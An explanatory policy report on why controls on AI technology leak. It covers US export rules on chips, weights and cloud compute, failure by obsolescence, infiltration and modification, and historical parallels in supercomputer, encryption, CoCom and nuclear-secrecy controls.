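# Why controls on AI technology are imperfect: obsolescence, infiltration and modification by new users

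## What is being controlled, and how can a control fail?

Governments and companies control AI technology through rules and technical measures that limit who can obtain or use advanced artificial intelligence. Export controls require a government licence to send listed goods, software or know-how to certain countries, organisations or people. Access controls, set by a company or a government, limit who may use a particular model or computing service.

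The United States has built the most elaborate set of AI controls, starting in October 2022 with tighter limits on exports to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) traces how US export law then spread from chips to trained models in January 2025, under a framework that the next administration dropped that May, and to running models in June 2026, with an order against the developer Anthropic. In November 2026 the law reached rented computing power. Governments mostly want to slow a rival's military and technical progress, while companies also want to keep their products away from criminals. All of these controls let some things through, for different reasons.

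### Training, running and altering a model

A current AI model consists mainly of weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Training takes a very large number of arithmetic operations. The total is called training compute and is counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the training compute of notable systems doubled roughly every six months from 2010 to 2023, because developers found that more compute reliably made systems more capable.

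Using a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. The same work estimates that a single running copy needs perhaps a few dozen, whereas training a leading model took tens of thousands. Altering a model is also cheap. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a small set of new examples, to suit it to a task or change its behaviour. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines distillation as training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". A group that could never have paid for the original training can therefore still run or alter the model, if it can get hold of it.

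How easily a control can fail depends on how the model is released. Users reach a hosted model over the internet, while the developer keeps the weights. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, according to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, and the gap has been shrinking.

### Five things a control can hold on to

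Chips are the easiest of the five to police. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* gives four reasons. Large clusters are detectable (20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling), a chip's owner can stop others from using it, anyone can count chips and measure their speed, and very few firms can make them. Very few firms can make the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, either. Chips are physical goods, shipped from manufacturer to server builder to data centre, often through resellers.

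Once a chip has been exported, the exporter has no reliable way to recall or even locate it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives location tracking built into the hardware its lowest readiness grade, reserved for ideas that lack a working prototype or have important parts still undefined. The law offers a partial substitute. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the November 2026 rule means a foreign data centre may need new US authorisation for chips it already has if it starts using them for restricted customers. The rule works only on owners who obey it or fear getting caught.

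Most AI developers rent their chips, and outside China three companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) dominate the rental market. The customer sends instructions, the data centre sends back results, and no hardware changes hands. The owner can end the rental at once but can't take back what the customer has already computed, which may include the weights of a finished model.

Weights are files that start out with the developer. They can be uploaded, downloaded or carried on a drive, and making a copy costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place. Nobody can recall them after they are published or stolen, and deleting the first copy doesn't delete the others.

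With a hosted model, by contrast, the developer holds the weights and only questions and answers cross the border. The developer can end access within hours, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it responded to the US order by switching off two models for every customer. Customers keep the answers they have already received, which makes distillation possible.

Know-how is the hardest thing to control. It is in researchers' heads, unpublished code and papers, and it spreads when people publish, talk or change jobs. Governments in free societies have few acceptable ways of stopping this. They also can't easily measure know-how, since a citation count is a poor guide to what a researcher could build for a new employer. Migration can also shift to a country's disadvantage without anyone breaking a rule. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a Stanford finding that the number of AI researchers and developers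 moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017.

### The instruments

The basic instrument is the export licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled items, and sellers must request permission to export them to certain destinations. BIS can also notify a single company by letter that a particular product now needs a licence, as it did with Anthropic. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) distinguishes export controls, which traditionally apply to all recipients for reasons of security and non-proliferation, from sanctions, which target a particular state or end-user to change its behaviour.

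That line has blurred, partly because of lists of barred companies. The American Entity List names organisations that need a licence even for goods that others in the same country can buy without one. BIS often changes the list and the technical rules together, as it did in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024).

Under the rule in BIS's *Deemed exports*, sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign person counts as an export even inside the United States. An engineer may therefore need a licence to explain a controlled process to a visiting foreign colleague. The rule exempts naturalised citizens and permanent residents. For someone with ties to two foreign countries, the most recent citizenship or permanent residence generally determines which country the export is treated as going to.

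Companies have instruments of their own. Their terms of service can shut out whole regions, and they can check who a customer is. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) is an example: the company already barred use in certain countries, and it tightened the rule because firms from those countries were getting in through subsidiaries elsewhere. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Some the developer trains into the model, so that it refuses. Others sit around it, as filters and monitoring. Finally there are licence terms, the conditions under which a developer lets others use its weights. (These have nothing to do with export licences. They are private contracts, and a developer enforces them by suing, if it ever learns of the breach.)

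### Why models fit export law badly

Export law was developed to control physical objects. Kolja Brockmann, in a 2026 account for SIPRI, explains that an official or exporter trying to classify an algorithm, a data set or a model under it has two categories to choose from, "software" and "technology". The law covers software if a control list describes it by technical parameters, or if someone has "specially designed or modified" it for the development, production or use of a controlled item. Technology means specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product, and the law covers it only if it is "required" to reach the controlled level of performance.

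Both tests depend on what an item is for, which works well enough for a missile guidance program. A basic learning algorithm is useful for almost everything, so in most cases it would not meet the "required" test, even when the finished model built with it is controlled. Raw training data has the same problem. But developers select, label and package their data, and in Brockmann's account this work builds intention into the data set, which someone classifying it can then use as evidence. Many arms producers commission their own data, which makes it easier to classify. General-purpose models sold off the shelf are harder to classify because they may end up in weapons even though nobody designed them for that use.

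Export controls generally exempt material in the public domain. This exemption covers most published algorithms and is hard to reconcile with any attempt to control openly released weights. States do have catch-all controls for unlisted items, but these apply when the destination is a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme, or a military end use in a country under a UN arms embargo, so someone has to know or suspect the end use. Enforcement is also hard because software transfers don't go through customs, and the authorities depend on audits and digital forensics to prove that they happened. Some researchers don't realise that they are exporters.

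It is also unclear how controls apply to hosted software, because the user never receives a copy. WorldECR (2025), reporting an earlier SIPRI analysis, notes that states apply their controls to cloud services differently. In the United States, WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts, BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not subject to export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. The November 2026 rule departs from that advice for large amounts of AI computing supplied to companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries. BIS (2026) says it made the change because such arrangements let barred customers get around the limits on shipping chips.

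One way to avoid the classification problem is to define a control by a numerical threshold instead of by purpose. Dave Aitel argues for this in *We Need a Drastic Rethink on Export Controls for AI* by criticising a January 2020 US rule on software that finds objects in aerial and satellite imagery. The rule set no numerical threshold and instead described a program with a graphical interface that normalises images and trains a neural network on positive and negative examples. Aitel points out that most of this is ordinary machine-learning work. The same code could sort medical scans and fall outside the rule. He concludes that the more generally useful a technology is, the less a control on one use can achieve.

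The January 2025 framework controlled closed-weight models whose training had taken more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. This threshold is much clearer than "specially designed", and an exporter can check it, but a fixed number becomes outdated as methods and hardware improve. This one was never in force long enough for that to happen, because the November 2026 rule removed the list entry for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

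### Three ways of failing

Obsolescence occurs when technical progress makes a restricted capability available in a form the control doesn't cover, so the control loses its effect. For example, a concert hall's ban on camcorders no longer prevents filming once audiences carry phones that film, even if staff still enforce the ban.

Infiltration means getting a restricted item or capability through smuggling, espionage, insiders or a false identity. An everyday example is a teenager who buys beer with an older brother's identity card.

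Adversarial modification means changing a model after release so that it does what its developer tried to prevent. It is like removing the speed limiter from a moped, which an owner can do even if he bought the moped legally and the shop checked his papers.

Every control has to describe what it covers. As the technology advances, that description becomes outdated, and the control can stop working without anyone breaking the law. Infiltration is a failure of the boundary, in which an item gets across even though it is exactly what the rule describes. Modification is a failure of the conditions attached to use, in which a person who is permitted to have the technology doesn't keep to the terms. This can happen even when the definition is good and the boundary has held.

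Different failures need different remedies. Lowering a chip threshold does not stop a buyer who lies on a form, and better customs inspection does not stop someone from retraining a model they lawfully downloaded. Exposure to each failure also depends on what is being controlled. Access to an open-weight model can no longer be restricted, so control depends entirely on the conditions of use, which are weak. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that users can trivially disable external safeguards such as content filters, and can tamper with the model itself as they like. A hosted model is much better protected against tampering, because users can change it only in ways the developer's service allows, but a false identity may be enough to gain access. Failures can also combine, as when a thief takes a model's weights and then removes its safeguards.

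### What "imperfect" can mean

People who call a control leaky are usually referring to the share of attempts that get through. Two other measures are at least as important. One is added burden, meaning the extra money, effort and risk a barred party faces compared with a permitted one. The other is lead time, meaning how long the control delays a barred party in reaching a given capability.

A control can look terrible on the first measure and good on the last. In an invented example, a barred buyer wants 50,000 chips, and four out of five smuggled consignments arrive. To avoid notice, each consignment holds only 500 chips, and the middlemen can arrange five a month. So 2,000 chips arrive each month, and the full order takes 25 months. If an open purchase would have taken four months, the control has delayed the buyer by 21 months, even though 80 per cent of consignments got through. If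 the middlemen also charge 40 per cent over list price and the buyer bears the losses, each chip that arrives costs 1.4 / 0.8 = 1.75 times the list price. If training compute at the frontier keeps doubling every six months, it grows about elevenfold over those 21 months.

The result depends on the buyer needing many chips, each of which has to make the journey. With model weights, one successful theft is enough to lose the whole model. If a control stops 99 per cent of attempts and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 87 per cent for 200 attempts.

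Which measure to use depends on what the control is for. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs describes the US chip rules of December 2024 as aimed at delaying China's development of advanced AI, so lead time is the natural way to judge them. For a safeguard meant to keep a model from helping someone build a biological weapon, the share of attempts that succeed matters much more, because a single success could be a disaster.

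None of the three is easy to observe. Successful smuggling goes unreported, so the share of attempts that get through is always partly a guess. Measuring lead time requires estimating how fast the barred party would have moved without the control. A perfect score can also be misleading. Aitel quotes a joke among export-control specialists that a control is completely successful once every business that used to export the item has moved to China and no longer needs to export it.

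## What happened to earlier controls on computers, encryption, machine tools and nuclear technology?

Historians and auditors have had time to assess four older controls: US limits on powerful computers, US limits on encryption, the Western embargo on technology for the Soviet bloc, and the secrecy around nuclear weapons. All four leaked, though by different routes, and they delayed the spread of the technology by anywhere from a few days to several years.

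### High-performance computers

Through the mid-1980s, nearly every computer sale to a communist country needed US government approval. The personal computer made this unworkable. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study commissioned by the US government, describes how manufacturers around the world were making millions of small machines and selling them through more dealers than anyone could watch. In January 1985, the Commerce Department gave up controlling the first of these machines, including IBM's PC-XT. After that, the controls focused mainly on supercomputers, and officials had to decide what counted as one.

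At first the United States and Japan, the two main suppliers of supercomputers, kept a list of the ten or so fastest machines. In 1991 they instead defined a supercomputer as any computer rated at 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) or more. The rating depends only on the hardware, not on the program the machine runs. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, tracks the threshold over the next decade. The table gives the level above which a civilian buyer in a country such as China or Russia needed a licence.

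| Date | Threshold (MTOPS) |
| --- | --- |
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Military buyers in the same countries had lower limits (2,000 in 1996 and 6,500 under the 1999 change) until August 2000, when one limit replaced both. GAO, the audit office of Congress (then called the General Accounting Office), counts seven revisions after 1993 in *Export Controls* (2002), with the limit rising nearly a thousandfold, or doubling about once a year. By 2004, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, or 30 to 60 times the speed of the supercomputer of 1992.

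Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer released on 31 August 1999, was fast enough to fall under US export controls. TechJunkie, a consumer website, puts the 450 MHz model at 2,775 MTOPS. A 1997 law required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before shipping anything above 2,000 MTOPS to some 50 countries, and if any of the agencies consulted objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence. President Clinton had already decided to raise the notification level to 6,500, but the law required him to report to Congress and then wait. The notice in the Federal Register (1999) puts the delay at about 180 days from 26 July. For its first few months on sale, the G4 was therefore covered by rules written for weapons laboratories. Freethink quotes Steve Jobs as saying that the government had classed the G4 as a supercomputer and that Apple was "prohibited from exporting it to over 50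 nations". This overstated the rule, which required notice and allowed objections, but it was good publicity, and Apple ran a television advertisement showing tanks surrounding the machine. The restriction on the G4 ended early in 2000, when the higher notification level took effect.

### Why a threshold can't sit below what anyone can buy

Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart had predicted this kind of trouble. They reason that computer controls make sense only if some important military problem requires a powerful computer, some hostile country has the skill to work on that problem, and powerful computers have features that make them controllable. They think all three conditions held during the Cold War, and they asked whether any threshold could still satisfy them in 1995.

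To answer it, they work out two bounds. The lower bound is the performance of the best computer that a barred country can build itself or that nobody can realistically stop it from buying. Whether a computer is controllable depends on its size, its price, how many units the maker has sold, whether it sells them directly or through resellers, and how easily the owner can upgrade it. They assume that a model becomes uncontrollable about two years after launch, when a mature market exists. If the government sets its threshold below this bound, barred buyers can still get the computers with little extra money or effort, manufacturers lose sales needlessly, and the rule loses credibility, which weakens enforcement of the parts that could have worked.

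The upper bound is the lowest computing requirement of any military application that freely available machines can't yet handle. A threshold above that level would leave some machines that can run the application uncontrolled. A workable threshold has to lie between the two bounds.

In mid-1995, the study put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS, low enough for controls to still cover two clusters of applications. One, in weapons research and development, began at about 7,000 MTOPS. The other, in military operations such as detailed weather forecasting and defence against anti-ship missiles, began at about 10,000. But the study expected the lower bound to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade, which would put it above the start of both clusters. The computing power needed for any given application also tends to fall, because programmers find better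 methods. Some of the most valuable military work was already out of reach of the controls. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat a much-cited story that the designers of the F-22 fighter used a Cray supercomputer rated at only 958 MTOPS.

The Stanford study's logic is hard to fault, but its numbers were poorly supported. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticizes the study for offering no empirical evidence that machines at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. For instance, the number of units at which tracking becomes difficult could be anything from 200 to several thousand. GAO also found that countries such as China could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. This only partly answers the Stanford argument, which was mostly about the resale of American machines, but it suggests that the controls still had some effect. The administration followed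 neither side consistently. It adopted the Stanford figure of 7,000 for civilian buyers but set the military limit at 2,000, well below the level the study called uncontrollable. Officials could not explain to GAO how they had arrived at the military limit.

By 1998 the Stanford researchers were less confident. In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) concluded that hardware controls were still viable "although much weaker than in the past". They found it increasingly hard to name an application that was extremely important, that a hostile country could carry out, and that needed computers the United States could still control.

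Clustering was a large part of the reason export controls on computers worked poorly. Engineers can link many ordinary computers to work on one problem, but the export rules applied to each machine separately. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had already built clusters from readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit then in force. GAO called the whole system "ineffective" for this reason. Raising the limit to 70,000 MTOPS would not have helped, because people could build larger clusters.

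The State and Defense Departments disagreed about how useful clusters were. In 2002 the State Department argued that clustering had made the controls pointless, but a Defense Department analysis of October 2001 had concluded that a cluster could not match a single powerful machine. Officials at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory told GAO that clusters are easier to build than to operate, because without the manufacturer's software the staff must schedule jobs and move data by hand. GAO also noted that countries of concern had had difficulty building powerful single machines themselves.

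The last big increase also rested on a wrong forecast. The White House justified raising the threshold to 190,000 MTOPS by saying that ten named companies would be selling servers that powerful in early 2002. When GAO contacted the companies, only one was making such a server. The Commerce Department had relied on what industry told it. Technical progress did push the threshold up, but by the end manufacturers had pushed it higher than that progress required.

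Some buyers broke the rules. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov obtained IBM computers without a licence (16 according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, 17 according to GAO), and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine. A Chinese military research institute in Changsha got a Sun Microsystems machine through a Hong Kong distributor and had to send it back. Another concern was that buyers would import a permitted computer and then add processors until it exceeded the limit. When GAO asked, the agencies had no evidence that this had happened.

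In 1998 the Energy Department concluded that how much a barred country gained from controlled computers depended more on its nuclear test data than on the computers. A new nuclear state could design only simple weapons, for which personal computers were enough. China stood to gain the most, especially if a treaty banned further testing, because it had test results to feed into simulations but less experience than Russia, which already had a long record of tests.

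### Encryption

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the end of 1996, US law treated it as a munition, and exporters needed permission from the State Department. In practice, the length of the key mattered most. A key of *n* bits has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible values, and an eavesdropper with no better method has to try them one by one. Under a 1992 arrangement between the software industry and the National Security Agency, companies could export mass-market products quickly if the key had no more than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, which an intelligence agency could search much more easily than a hobbyist could in 1992.

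People outside government could soon break encryption that met the 40-bit export limit. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a 40-bit message from Netscape's browser in about eight days, using idle machines at his institute. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke another 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 workstations. The limit had been a compromise between usable security for customers and easy reading for the government, but it stayed in place as faster computers removed the security.

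Foreigners could get strong encryption while the US still restricted its export. Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote a program called PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), which used much longer keys, and released it for free in June 1991. Someone posted it on the internet, and within days people abroad had copies. Customs spent about three years investigating whether Zimmermann had exported a munition. The government closed the case in January 1996 without charging him, and by then people all over the world were using PGP.

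The rules also exempted printed matter, even when it contained the same code as a controlled disk, so exporters could openly send code abroad on paper. In 1994 the State Department told Phil Karn, an engineer, that he could freely export a cryptography textbook but needed a licence to export a floppy disk containing the code printed in it. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. In 1997 Zimmermann's company printed the code of a new version in volumes totalling more than 6,000 pages and legally shipped them to Europe, where volunteers scanned the pages and turned them back into a working program.

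Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code is speech and that requiring a licence to publish it is therefore a form of censorship. A federal judge agreed in 1996, and a panel of the appeals court upheld her ruling by two votes to one in May 1999. The panel's decision never became settled law, because the full court withdrew it and agreed to rehear the case, and the government changed the regulations before the court could rule.

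Under the rules of January 2000, companies could export retail encryption products with keys of any length after a single technical review, except to a handful of embargoed states. People could post source code publicly if they notified the government. The lawsuits and industry complaints about lost business had contributed to these changes. A 1999 survey by Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University had found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, many of them using strong algorithms, so a buyer in Germany, for example, could get good encryption from a German company.

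The control therefore stopped determined users for days at most, but it held for roughly eight years against everyone else, which was probably what intelligence agencies cared about. Most people use whatever security comes with their software, and Netscape shipped a 40-bit version of its browser abroad while Americans could get 128 bits. The policy also continued to weaken security after it ended. In 2015 researchers found that many web servers still accepted the weakened "export-grade" encryption of the 1990s, and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using it.

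### CoCom and the Soviet Union

Encryption escaped controls because it was information, but some machine tools weighing tonnes also reached the Soviet bloc, with export papers from friendly governments. In 1949 the United States and its allies had set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep militarily useful technology from the bloc. CoCom was not based on a treaty. Its members met in Paris, agreed on lists of banned goods, and relied on each other's officials to enforce them until they disbanded the committee in 1994.

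*Hard Then, Harder Now*, a recent study of CoCom's record, concludes that the committee worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its list was short. In the 1970s relations with Moscow improved, and members began asking for exceptions, eventually thousands a year. In one case the Nixon administration let an American company sell the Soviet Union machines for grinding precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. The Soviet Union also stole Western technology on a large scale. The KGB had set up a department for this in 1963, and by the early 1980s it had about a thousand officers doing this work around the world. They used dummy companies, bribed customs officials and placed agents in Western firms.

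The best-known breach involved a Japanese company, Toshiba Machine, and a Norwegian state arms maker, Kongsberg. In the early 1980s they sold a Leningrad shipyard computer-controlled milling machines that could shape large propellers precisely. Smoother propellers are quieter, and NATO found submarines by listening for them. *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, by Galeev and Sastry, describes how the sale got past officials in both countries. Norway's trade ministry recorded the goods as spare parts for a civilian plant, and Japan's recorded the machines as older models that were not on the CoCom list. The suppliers kept adjusting the software at the Soviet site until 1984. Toshiba Machine had turned down earlier Soviet requests but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment.

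Washington found out about the sale of the milling machines years later and imposed sanctions on the suppliers. By then the newer Soviet submarines were much harder to track, but the machines were not the only reason. John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer who sold secrets to Moscow until 1985, had already told the Soviet navy how easily the Americans could hear its submarines, so it had good reason to work on making them quieter anyway.

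The VAX case is a more typical diversion, in which a legally sold item reaches a barred buyer. VAX computers, made by the American firm Digital Equipment, were powerful machines for engineering work. Richard Müller, a West German dealer, bought them through a South African front company and sent them towards the Soviet Union. In late 1983, customs officers in West Germany and Sweden seized several containers. Galeev and Sastry list the affair among those that directly helped Soviet missile and aerospace design, though that help would have had to come from equipment that arrived before the seizures.

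Estimates of how much time CoCom's controls gained are hard to reconcile. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Defense Department's export controls, said in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. The Defense Department later calculated from documents supplied by a KGB defector that Soviet acquisitions had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. If both estimates refer to the same lead, the 1978 figure is too low to match the later estimate. Both came from a department that was arguing for strict controls. *Hard Then, Harder Now* treats the economist Philip Hanson's study of Soviet acquisition as the authoritative one, and Hanson says only that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development.

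Supercomputers seem to have been an exception to this leakage. Goodman and colleagues found few cases in which the Soviet Union or its allies covertly acquired and used one, and they call the policy "effective beyond reasonable expectations". Only a few firms made supercomputers, the machines were enormous, and the manufacturers knew all their customers.

Historians give at least as much weight to what happened after the goods arrived. Soviet engineers obtained Western designs and copied them exactly. By the time they had reproduced a whole production line, Western firms had newer technology, so the copy was obsolete when it started working. Soviet managers also had little reason to take risks with unfamiliar equipment. At one chemical plant, they made the British supplier rewrite its instructions to specify which way to turn a valve and with how many hands. Galeev and Sastry describe ministries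 and factories bidding against each other for imports, so that a truck plant, military factories, the state tourism agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all be after one IBM computer. The armed forces, which had the best engineers and priority for supplies, did better, but little of what they learned reached the civilian economy.

It is difficult to say what CoCom achieved, because the Soviet Union fell behind both in technologies it was denied and in technologies it managed to get. The embargo can't explain why it fell behind in the technologies it got, but it may have contributed to the lag in the others. A late start does more harm to a country that copies slowly, because its copy is further out of date by the time it works.

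### Nuclear secrets

The most sensitive part of nuclear weapons technology was know-how, and the people who leaked it had authorized access to it. Klaus Fuchs was a German-born physicist who joined the British team at Los Alamos in 1944. By June 1945, a month before the first nuclear test, he had given a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, including the implosion method that squeezes the plutonium until it explodes. The Soviet Union tested a close copy on 29 August 1949. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

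The congressional committee on atomic energy estimated in 1951 that espionage had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. David Holloway reports in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that, by the best estimates, the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without the intelligence by 1951 or 1952, two or three years later than it did. Soviet physicists had also been working on their own design, and they tested it in September 1951, which roughly supports that estimate. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, later wrote that it weighed about half as much as the copy of the American bomb and had twice the explosive power. They had built the copy first because they knew the American design worked and because Stalin wanted a bomb quickly.

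Even with a stolen description of the bomb, the Soviet Union still had to make plutonium. That meant finding uranium, of which it had very little in 1945, then building a reactor and a chemical plant to extract the plutonium from the fuel. Soviet troops found about a hundred tonnes of uranium compounds in Germany at the end of the war, and Khariton recalled hearing from Igor Kurchatov, the head of the project, that this find saved about a year. That is perhaps a third to two-thirds of the time that espionage saved. The production reactor started only in June 1948, and corroding fuel soon forced a long repair. The physicists also had to check the stolen figures, since they couldn't rule out that the Americans had planted errors.

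A. Q. Khan stole the means of enriching uranium, which is closer to the real bottleneck in building a bomb. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked from 1972 to 1975 for a Dutch engineering firm. Its client was Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriched uranium in fast-spinning centrifuges. The firm had him translate confidential design documents. In December 1975 he went home to Pakistan with centrifuge designs and, at least as usefully, the names of the companies that made the parts. Pakistan then bought from those companies. Export lists covered complete centrifuges better than special steel tubes or the electrical units that drive the motors. Britain restricted those electrical units only after a first consignment had left.

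Even so, Pakistan took more than two years to enrich any uranium and could not build a weapon until the mid-1980s. It tested its first bombs in 1998, a date that reflects politics more than engineering. The time Khan saved is harder to estimate than the time Fuchs saved, because Pakistan never finished a centrifuge of its own design for comparison. Khan may have saved less time than his reputation suggests. Scott Kemp argued in *International Security* in 2014 that small teams in several countries had developed working centrifuges without significant foreign help, often within a few years.

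Khan later sold what he had taken, and his customers' experience is a better guide to the value of stolen designs than his own. Iran got centrifuge drawings and sample parts in 1987 but didn't run a linked set of machines at its Natanz plant until 2006. Libya ordered parts for 10,000 centrifuges and received drawings of a bomb, but when it gave up the programme in December 2003 it had not enriched uranium in any useful amount, and many of the parts were still in their crates. Neither country had Pakistan's pool of trained engineers, and money and blueprints didn't make up for the shortage.

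### The four cases compared

| Control | How it gave way | Time it bought | Main cause of failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computers | Ordinary machines became fast enough, and users could link them; a few diversions | Never measured; the level considered controllable rose every year | A fixed number for a moving technology |
| Encryption | Free software, printed code, foreign products | Days for determined users, about eight years for most others | The knowledge was public and copying cost nothing |
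| CoCom | Theft, front companies, false licence papers, official exceptions | Perhaps two to five years in electronics | Allies and firms wanted the sales |
| Nuclear secrets | Insiders with authorised access | One and a half to three years for the Soviet bomb design; no firm figure for centrifuges | A few trusted people knew enough |

Obsolescence was the main problem for the computer and encryption controls, while infiltration weakened CoCom and nuclear secrecy. Hardly any of the damage came from buyers modifying what they had lawfully bought. The closest case was the fear that importers would upgrade their computers, but no evidence of this emerged.

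These delays measure different things. The Fuchs figure is the time the theft saved, which is also the time that perfect secrecy about the design would have added. The CoCom figure is the lead that remained despite a great deal of theft, and nobody can say how much of it the embargo caused. Famous leaks are also not a fair sample of controls in general, but one difference between the cases is large despite these uncertainties. Someone who downloaded PGP needed only a computer to use it, while a Soviet engineer with a stolen design still needed uranium, a reactor or a factory that could work to the right tolerances, which took years whether or not the secret had leaked.

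## Why do performance limits on AI chips keep being rewritten?

In the 1990s American officials kept raising the limit on computer exports because ordinary computers kept getting faster. The limits on AI chips, introduced in October 2022, have also changed repeatedly, but mostly for other reasons. Nvidia, the American company that sells most of these chips, twice designed products that fell just under the limit. Running AI models became a bigger part of AI computing, and it depends on chip properties the limits didn't cover. Since 2025 the US government has changed its mind several times about what Chinese companies should be able to buy.

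### How the rules measure a chip

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced the first general limits, which took effect on 21 October. A chip needed a licence for China only if it both scored at least 4,800 on a scale of processing speed and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, a figure set out in ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). BIS would normally refuse the licence. Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, only just met both conditions, with a score of about 4,990 and a transfer rate of exactly 600 GB/s. The government had already told Nvidia by letter on 26 August 2022 that it needed a licence to sell the A100 and its forthcoming successor, the H100, to China.

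Exporters found several ways to calculate the score, so a year later BIS gave it a stricter definition and a name, total processing performance (TPP). The formula in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of what a neural network does. The formula includes a factor of 2 because manufacturers count each step as two operations. The advertised speeds on their datasheets already include this doubling, so an exporter multiplies that speed by the bit length.

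Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, more than three times the limit. With 16-bit numbers it runs at half the speed, and 989 × 16 gives almost the same result. Multiplying by bit length prevents manufacturers from escaping the limit by quoting the lower speed for longer numbers. If different bit lengths give different results, the highest one counts. The rule ignores the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for calculations in which many of the numbers are zero.

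### Chips designed to fit under the limit

Nvidia was selling a legal alternative to the A100 within about a month of the first rule. This chip, the A800, was an A100 with its transfer rate cut from 600 to 400 GB/s. The H800 was an H100 with the same kind of cut, from 900 to 400 GB/s. Both chips still exceeded the limit on processing speed, but the rule required a licence only for chips that also met the transfer-rate threshold, so neither needed one.

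The slower links made training less efficient, because the work of training a large model is split among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and a chip that waits for data is idle. The loss was evidently tolerable, since BIS gave as one reason for its 2023 rule that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable" capability for training. National Law Review explains that the new rule dropped the transfer test and made 4,800 enough by itself to trigger the controls. Both the A800 and the H800 now needed a licence. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* describes the change as an attempt to stop companies from engineering products to fall just below the threshold.

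Buyers can easily get around a limit on the speed of each chip by buying more, smaller chips, much as people in the 1990s linked ordinary computers into clusters. BIS's 2023 rule therefore added performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its silicon in square millimetres. The H100 has 814 mm² of silicon, so its density is 15,832 / 814 = 19.4. If a manufacturer cut the design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 limit, but its density would still be 19.4 because its area would shrink in proportion to its speed.

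The rule sorts data-centre chips as follows.

| TPP | Performance density | What a seller to China needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,800 or more | Any | A licence, which BIS will normally refuse |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | A licence, which BIS will normally refuse |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | To notify BIS, which has 25 days to object |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | To notify BIS, which has 25 days to object |

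The figure 5.92 is the density of a chip that just reaches 4,800 on about 811 mm² of silicon, close to the largest area that chipmakers can print in one exposure. Only silicon made with modern, three-dimensional transistors counts towards the area, so a designer can't lower the density by adding cheap silicon of an older type.

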